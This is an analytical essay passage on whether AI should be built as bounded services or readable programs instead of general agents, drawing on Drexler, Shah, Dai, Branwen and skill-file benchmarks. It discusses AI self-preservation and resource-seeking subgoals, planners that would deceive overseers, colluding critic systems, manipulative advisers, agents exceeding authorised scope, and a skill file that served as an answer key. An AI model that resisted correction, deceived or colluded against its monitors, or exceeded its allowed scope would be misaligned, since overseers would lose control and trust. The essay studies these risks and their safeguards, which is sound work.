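An audit of selected runs found several causes for these figures, and harmful instructions were only one of them. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex or Gemini CLI, the second session never opened the new file. In Claude Code, writing the file sometimes used up effort that the task needed. Some files were wrong. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, without qualification, so the agent's estimate of an object's mass was out by a factor of about a thousand. The curated file included a warning against that assumption. Ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading, so the standard of success was itself uncertain.

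In the clearest case of a model-written file beating the curated one, the model had listed the exact items that the test would check. The file worked as an answer key for one task, so its success isn't evidence of good instructions.

An earlier version of the experiment, cited in *SoK* (2026), found that model-written files lowered scores by only 1.3 points. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the experiment tests files written for one known task and used immediately, not systems designed to produce reusable files. One such system, *Skill∞* (2026), starts with a generic file and improves it automatically. It reports a pass rate of 60.7 percent on SkillsBench tasks, compared with 56.4 percent for human-curated files, 45.5 percent for no file and 42.9 percent for files the agent wrote without this process. These four figures come from the same comparison, and they suggest that people's advantage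 in writing these files may not last. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes.

Written skills are no longer scarce. Li and colleagues counted about two million published skills, with more than 33,000 appearing on a single day in April 2026. Agents now have to find the right one. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) had agents search a collection of 34,000 skills. The benefit of using skills shrank as the conditions became more realistic, and when the researchers removed the files curated for the tasks, results fell close to those with no skills. Cyc's specialists had a similar difficulty choosing among thousands of microtheories.

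### Readable programs from opaque models

Skill files still leave the work to a model that nobody can inspect. The essay *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* proposes having the model write a readable program for people to use instead of the model. The essay's example is medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy, but they can't try every question that might change its answer. If the model writes an expert system, they may be able to verify that no input makes that system recommend homeopathy.

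That guarantee is easy to make, because developers only need to check the list of treatments the program can print. Guaranteeing that the program always recommends the right treatment would require a specification of the right treatment, and MYCIN's judges could not agree on one.

A commenter objected that interesting tasks have many edge cases, which would break a stack of ad hoc rules as they did the old expert systems. The essay's author replied that the main problem with those systems was the labor of creating them, not their performance. Many language models working together might do 1,000 years' worth of programming on a problem in a weekend.

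The reply is convincing for upkeep. If a model drafted the roughly 3,100 rule changes XCON needed each year, and an expert took 15 minutes to review each, the review would take 775 hours, less than half of one person's working year. But the reply doesn't deal with cases like the cholera patient, where nobody had realised a rule was missing. More labour helps with such cases only if it includes looking for missing rules, for example by having models invent unusual patients and doctors judge the resulting advice.

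Each rule in a program can also be readable without anyone understanding the whole program. A person who spent ten seconds on each rule could read a million rules in about 2,800 hours, but could never check all 500 billion pairs of rules for the kind of interference that caused problems in XCON. Formal verification can cover all the interactions at once, but only for properties that someone has specified.

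Shane Legg gave another, mathematical reason to expect such programs to be large. In 2006 he proved that any program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity, again meaning the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence, must be roughly that complex itself. A short, readable program therefore can't be a very general predictor. The theorem applies equally to neural networks, and it doesn't rule out a large program divided into parts that people can understand one at a time.

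The essay also argues that if no readable program can do a chief executive's job, then nobody will ever fully explain a neural network that does it, since the explanation would amount to such a program. That may be true, but it only shows that writing the program and explaining the network could both fail. A compromise is to make part of the system readable. The chess program Stockfish uses ordinary code to search through moves and a small neural network to judge positions, which is easier to follow than one network that does everything.

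### Conjecture's roadmap

The AI company Conjecture has a more detailed plan for building systems out of small, readable programs, which it calls cognitive software. It defines this as software for tasks that someone could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but that programmers can't yet express in ordinary code. Its complaint about current AI is that developers can make a model more capable by adding data and computing power without understanding it any better. The roadmap has five phases:

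1. Build a platform, Tactics, on which people can write and run short programs that call a language model.
2. Develop a programming language, CTAC, for combining such calls. It borrows from proof software the idea of a command that tries a step and restores the earlier state if the step fails.
3. Combine many small programs into systems that cover more tasks while people can still follow them.
4. Teach models selected knowledge and check what they have learned from it. In the most ambitious version, a model would first learn patterns of reasoning without facts, and developers would then add the facts one by one.
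5. Write programs that solve problems in the way people do, so that people can follow and audit the reasoning. Conjecture calls this "cognitive emulation".

The third phase is closest to building competence one domain at a time, and Conjecture illustrates it with a 2023 system called Voyager. Voyager used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft by writing short programs. It saved the programs that worked and reused them in later ones. People can read these programs, limit what they do, or write their own. But the collection soon became untidy. Voyager saved a sensible program for making a chest, but it also saved two versions of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. XCON's programmers also accumulated redundant rules, but a model can produce them far faster. Conjecture wants to control this with better programming languages, measures of complexity, and human review.

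The roadmap reports no measurements of how well the approach works. Conjecture describes CTAC as an early proof of concept and says it can't afford to train a model without facts. Its programs also differ from the readable expert system in the essay because they call a language model while they run. A reader can see the order of the calls and limit what each one receives, but can't see why a call returned a particular answer.

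### Does the route depend on what it was meant to replace?

Another commenter on the essay argued that writing a readable, generally intelligent program probably already requires a general intelligence. The essay's author agreed but said this was beside the point, because the aim was to build a system people could trust, not to avoid building a general one.

That answer works for the essay, but not for the claim that building many bounded domains is a separate route to general competence. A model that can write a good specification for any field must already know a lot about every field. It got that knowledge from the broad training that the separate route was supposed to make unnecessary. The general models in SkillsBench could also do a third of the tasks without any domain files. If language models write the specifications, then a general system produces the bounded domains, and the original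 argument doesn't explain where the competence comes from.

The dependence is weaker than it looks in one respect, because the model writing the proofs doesn't have to be reliable. Suppose it finds a valid proof 14 percent of the time. If its attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in five attempts about 53 percent of the time (1 − 0.86⁵), and the checker would discard the failures. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. But any proof that passes a sound checker is valid, so a mediocre model can produce a program that is more dependable than the model itself. This doesn't help with capturing the user's intent, because no such checker exists for that.

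The results can also be used without the model that helped produce them. The programs that 3DGen produced can read internet data without a language model, and anyone can recheck their proofs. The tests that TiCoder's users approved remain useful whenever someone changes the program. Skill files are also reusable and work with models from different companies, but they need a model to read them.

Reuse can also save money. Suppose a pharmacy chain makes ten million drug interaction checks a year and a general model costs one cent per check, for a total of $100,000. If a model drafts a rule-based checker and pharmacists spend 500 hours reviewing it at $100 an hour, the checker costs about $50,000 and pays for itself in six months. The chain would then need the model only when a new drug or kind of interaction appeared, and it could keep using the checker if the owner withdrew the model.

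## Would a set of bounded systems be safer than one general system?

The pharmacy's drug interaction checker can do little harm outside its job. It reads the names of two drugs and prints a warning, and it can't send an email or move money. Drexler argues that developers could confine far more capable systems in much the same way, including systems that outperform people at their task, and so get the benefits of general AI without building a single powerful agent.

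### The case for bounded services

The danger Drexler wants to avoid comes from long-term goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that an agent with almost any such goal has a reason to keep itself running, protect its goal from changes, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that could turn everything within its reach into chess-playing machinery to achieve its goal of playing the best possible game of chess.

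A bounded task removes most of these reasons. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and acquiring a second data centre would not help it finish. Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a more intelligent translator could have the same small goal. In his 2019 summary of Drexler, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that a service might still pursue one of these subgoals if it helped before the task ended. If acquiring extra computers takes a day, it is no use for a ten-second translation but could be worthwhile in a research task that lasts a year.

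Training can also remove abilities that a task doesn't need. Drexler suggests that developers penalise a system during training for the computing power it uses, at more than the market price if necessary, to discourage planning outside the task. This part of the argument is weaker now than it was in 2019, because developers often start with a general model and adapt it, as with QwQ-Med-3, and the adapted model keeps many abilities it doesn't need for its new task. Compressing such a model into a small one for a single task comes closer to what Drexler had in mind.

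Narrow systems are also easier to test. If a component only predicts whether people would approve of a plan, developers can compare its predictions with people's answers. An agent with goals of its own might do well on the same test only because it had a reason to look good. Developers can also limit the information each component receives.

Finally, no single component has every ability, so developers can use some components to check others. One system might propose a plan while several others look for flaws in it. These checks fail if the systems collude, but Drexler expects collusion to be difficult among many systems with different training, information and roles, especially if they don't remember earlier tasks and one honest critic is enough to expose a deception.

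Suppose each critic has a 70 percent chance of spotting a misleading answer. Five independent critics would all miss it 0.24 percent of the time (0.3⁵). But five copies of one model may miss the same answers, so the chance that all five miss one could stay near 30 percent. Tomašev and colleagues counted a shared base model as an advantage for cooperation, but it is a drawback when the copies have to criticise one another.

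### What a system can do and what it may do

These arguments mostly concern what a system can do. Developers can also limit a capable system by instruction, but that limit is much weaker. The VerticalCAS table can produce only nine advisories, whatever the input, while a general model instructed to give only those nine could still write something else. In 2026 OpenAI and other developers reported that general agents did not reliably stay within their authorised scope. This is evidence only about limits set by instruction, because those agents were able to take actions they weren't permitted to take.

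Developers can put the stronger kind of limit on a general model too. A few lines of ordinary code can pass on the model's output if it is one of the nine advisories and discard anything else. This works well for a job with few possible outputs, but less well for a model that writes programs, since no short list covers all the useful ones. Cutting off network access also limits what the model can do, but only if the barrier holds against a system that may be very good at finding faults in software.

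Drexler pointed out that a released system need not keep learning, and stopping its learning would limit its ability. Shah thought this missed the main worry, which is about systems that learn or plan while in use. Even a network with fixed parameters could do this if it had access to an external memory. Many agents now keep notes between sessions, so developers who want a bounded service have to restrict its notes as well as freeze its parameters.

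### A planner is also a service

In the discussion under Shah's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai raised the case of a planning service that takes in a goal and returns a plan within a fixed time. This fits the definition of a bounded service, but the definition doesn't limit what the plan contains. If someone requests a cure for cancer, the planner might return a plan that involves deceiving anyone who could stop it, or even causing human extinction.

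Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. People could ask for a plan based on a sensible rather than literal reading of their request, and check it for problems before acting on it. He thought this made the danger easier to deal with, but couldn't really say why. One reason may be that a written plan stays the same while people examine it, so they can spend a month on it or have a second system criticise it.

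Drexler answers that nobody needs to set such a broad task. Cancer research already consists of many jobs, such as developing techniques, modelling biological systems and choosing which projects to fund, and different AI systems could help with each. Laws and institutional rules already require humans to oversee much of this work. This is a good answer for hospitals and drug companies, though whoever coordinates the jobs still needs a broad view of the goal.

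Both answers depend on someone reviewing the plan. Dai expected that anyone in a hurry to build an agent would have the planner write plans for machines instead of people. The post *Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI may be its owner's most useful resource, so the best plan may use the AI as an agent. A reviewer can reject that plan, but may then have to accept a less effective one.

The planner might also influence the reviewer. Drexler argues that an adviser rewarded for whatever happens after it gives advice gains by persuading the client to choose the option it favours. Developers can remove that incentive by instead rewarding the adviser for finding options that would work well if the client chose them. He concedes that competition may still favour advisers whose messages are appealing rather than accurate.

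### Putting services together

A loop of bounded services can act like an agent, pursuing one goal over many steps while each service stays within its own limits. Suppose a planner chooses the next step, a second service carries it out, and a third reports the result to the planner. If each round takes ten minutes, the loop will work toward the same goal for about a week over a thousand rounds.

Critics of Drexler's scheme see a dilemma. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure it is safe by itself, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. The critics worry most about the overseer that assigns work to the other services, since it may need to understand the whole project and follow it for months.

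A defender of bounded services can propose dividing the overseer's work among them too, and can point out that a translator also needs broad knowledge but isn't dangerous. The question is then whether a divided overseer works as well as an undivided one. Shah expected a single agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once developers could build one, because systems trained as a whole had already beaten more structured ones in vision and language. OpenAI's o3 later provided another example when it beat the hand-designed contest strategy.

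Drexler accepts that people could build dangerous agents from services, and writes that there is no bright line between the two. Four years later, in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, he wrote that such agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". But he expects people to have very capable services first, and to be able to use them to prepare defences.

Dai asked what would cause the delay, since as soon as the services existed, anyone could use them to build an agent. Shah suggested that Drexler would see little to gain from building one, because it would not be much more capable than the services. Dai replied that the world then wouldn't need the special defences against agents that Drexler discusses at length. The expected order, with services before agents, also looks doubtful in 2026. Companies already sell general agents, and nobody has a comprehensive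 set of bounded services, though Drexler was writing about much more powerful systems of both kinds.

### Harm from systems that meet their specifications

A system can also cause harm by doing exactly what its specification requires. Drexler describes XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives include forming supportive emotional relationships and making conversations as long as possible, and reports that it does this very well. A proof that XiaoIce met this specification would not help a user who neglected everything else to talk to it.

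Building one domain at a time helps a little here, because people can find and change a bad objective in one service more easily than they can correct the overall aims of a general agent. But a service with millions of users can do a lot of damage before anyone fixes it. Human oversight may not prevent that damage, since people often choose things that turn out to be bad for them. Drexler compares such services to foods that stimulate the appetite regardless of their effect on health.

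Other harms arise when systems that each work correctly interact. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions navigation apps that may make traffic worse by finding the best route for each driver separately. A standard example from traffic theory shows how this can happen.

Suppose 4,000 people drive from one town to another by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. If the drivers split evenly, each spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, or 65 minutes in total.

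The council then opens a very short link between the routes, so that drivers can use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, so every app recommends the link. All 4,000 drivers take it, and the journey now lasts 80 minutes. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, which would take 85 minutes.

Each app has met its specification, but everyone arrives 15 minutes later than before. The council could close the link or set a standard for the whole road network, but someone would first have to work out what was causing the delay. Drexler expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, and thinks developers will learn from small failures before large ones occur. That is reasonable for traffic, where a week of delays does limited damage, but less reassuring for services that control power stations or weapons.

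Drexler also notes that an economy of services would tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, even if no single service has these goals, because useful services stay in operation and earn money. He denies that this gives the economy a will of its own, but a system of services can do harm without one, as in the traffic example, where nobody intended the delay.

### Whether developers would accept the limits

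Branwen's main argument is that competition will push developers from tools to agents. A tool recommends an action to a person, while an agent takes the action itself. As AI improves, the person becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose a decision takes 50 minutes to analyze and 10 minutes for a person to approve. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the total falls from 60 minutes to 11. After that, faster AI can save at most one more minute, while removing the person would save ten.

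People may also contribute less as AI improves. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of chess contests in which people played with the help of programs. At first, people improved the programs' play by choosing among the suggested moves, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games. Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tool AIs, because agents can choose what data to collect and how long to work on each problem.

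The essay gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since the agent can choose to only give advice. This shows only that the best agent is at least as good at the task as a tool, and leaves out the cost of training the agent and the damage it might do. Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also argues that AI companies are making their systems more like agents because users want agents and building them makes business sense.

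Drexler agrees that speed favours AI control of tasks such as financial trading and launching defensive missiles. But he expects people to keep control of strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose one quickly. Critics reply that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on the AI's advice.

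Whether a company keeps human approval for a decision probably depends as much on the decision's frequency as on its importance. Ten minutes of approval is little work for a decision the company makes once a year. For one it makes a thousand times a day, approval would take 167 hours a day, the full-time work of about 21 people. Companies are therefore most likely to remove people from frequent, minor decisions, which can still do a great deal of harm in total.

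Competition sometimes favours bounded systems for fixed, common jobs, as with the pharmacy's checker. The pressure towards agents is greatest for work that keeps changing or crosses several fields, which is also where bounded systems are weakest.

Developers might accept slower systems if their competitors had to use them too. Airlines can't gain an advantage by fitting an untested collision-avoidance system, because regulators decide which ones they may use. Drexler thought guidelines could limit developers to bounded services without making them give up much, so that only bad actors would have much reason to ignore the guidelines. If Branwen is right about the advantages of agents, ordinary companies would have a reason to ignore them too, and governments would need an enforceable rule.

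An inspector would need a workable definition of a bounded system. The rule could limit which tools and accounts a product can use, what it can store between tasks, and how long it can run before a person must approve the next step. An inspector can check these limits without judging the system's aims. A time limit on each task isn't enough, because the loop of planner, worker and reporter can continue the same work from one task to the next.

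The rule would have to apply to the finished product, since each service in the loop, on its own, would pass an inspection. It would have to cover people who download a general model and connect it to tools at home, where inspectors are unlikely to find it. It would also have to apply in every country with capable developers, although ARIA's programme now considers timely international agreement on its own safeguards less likely than before.
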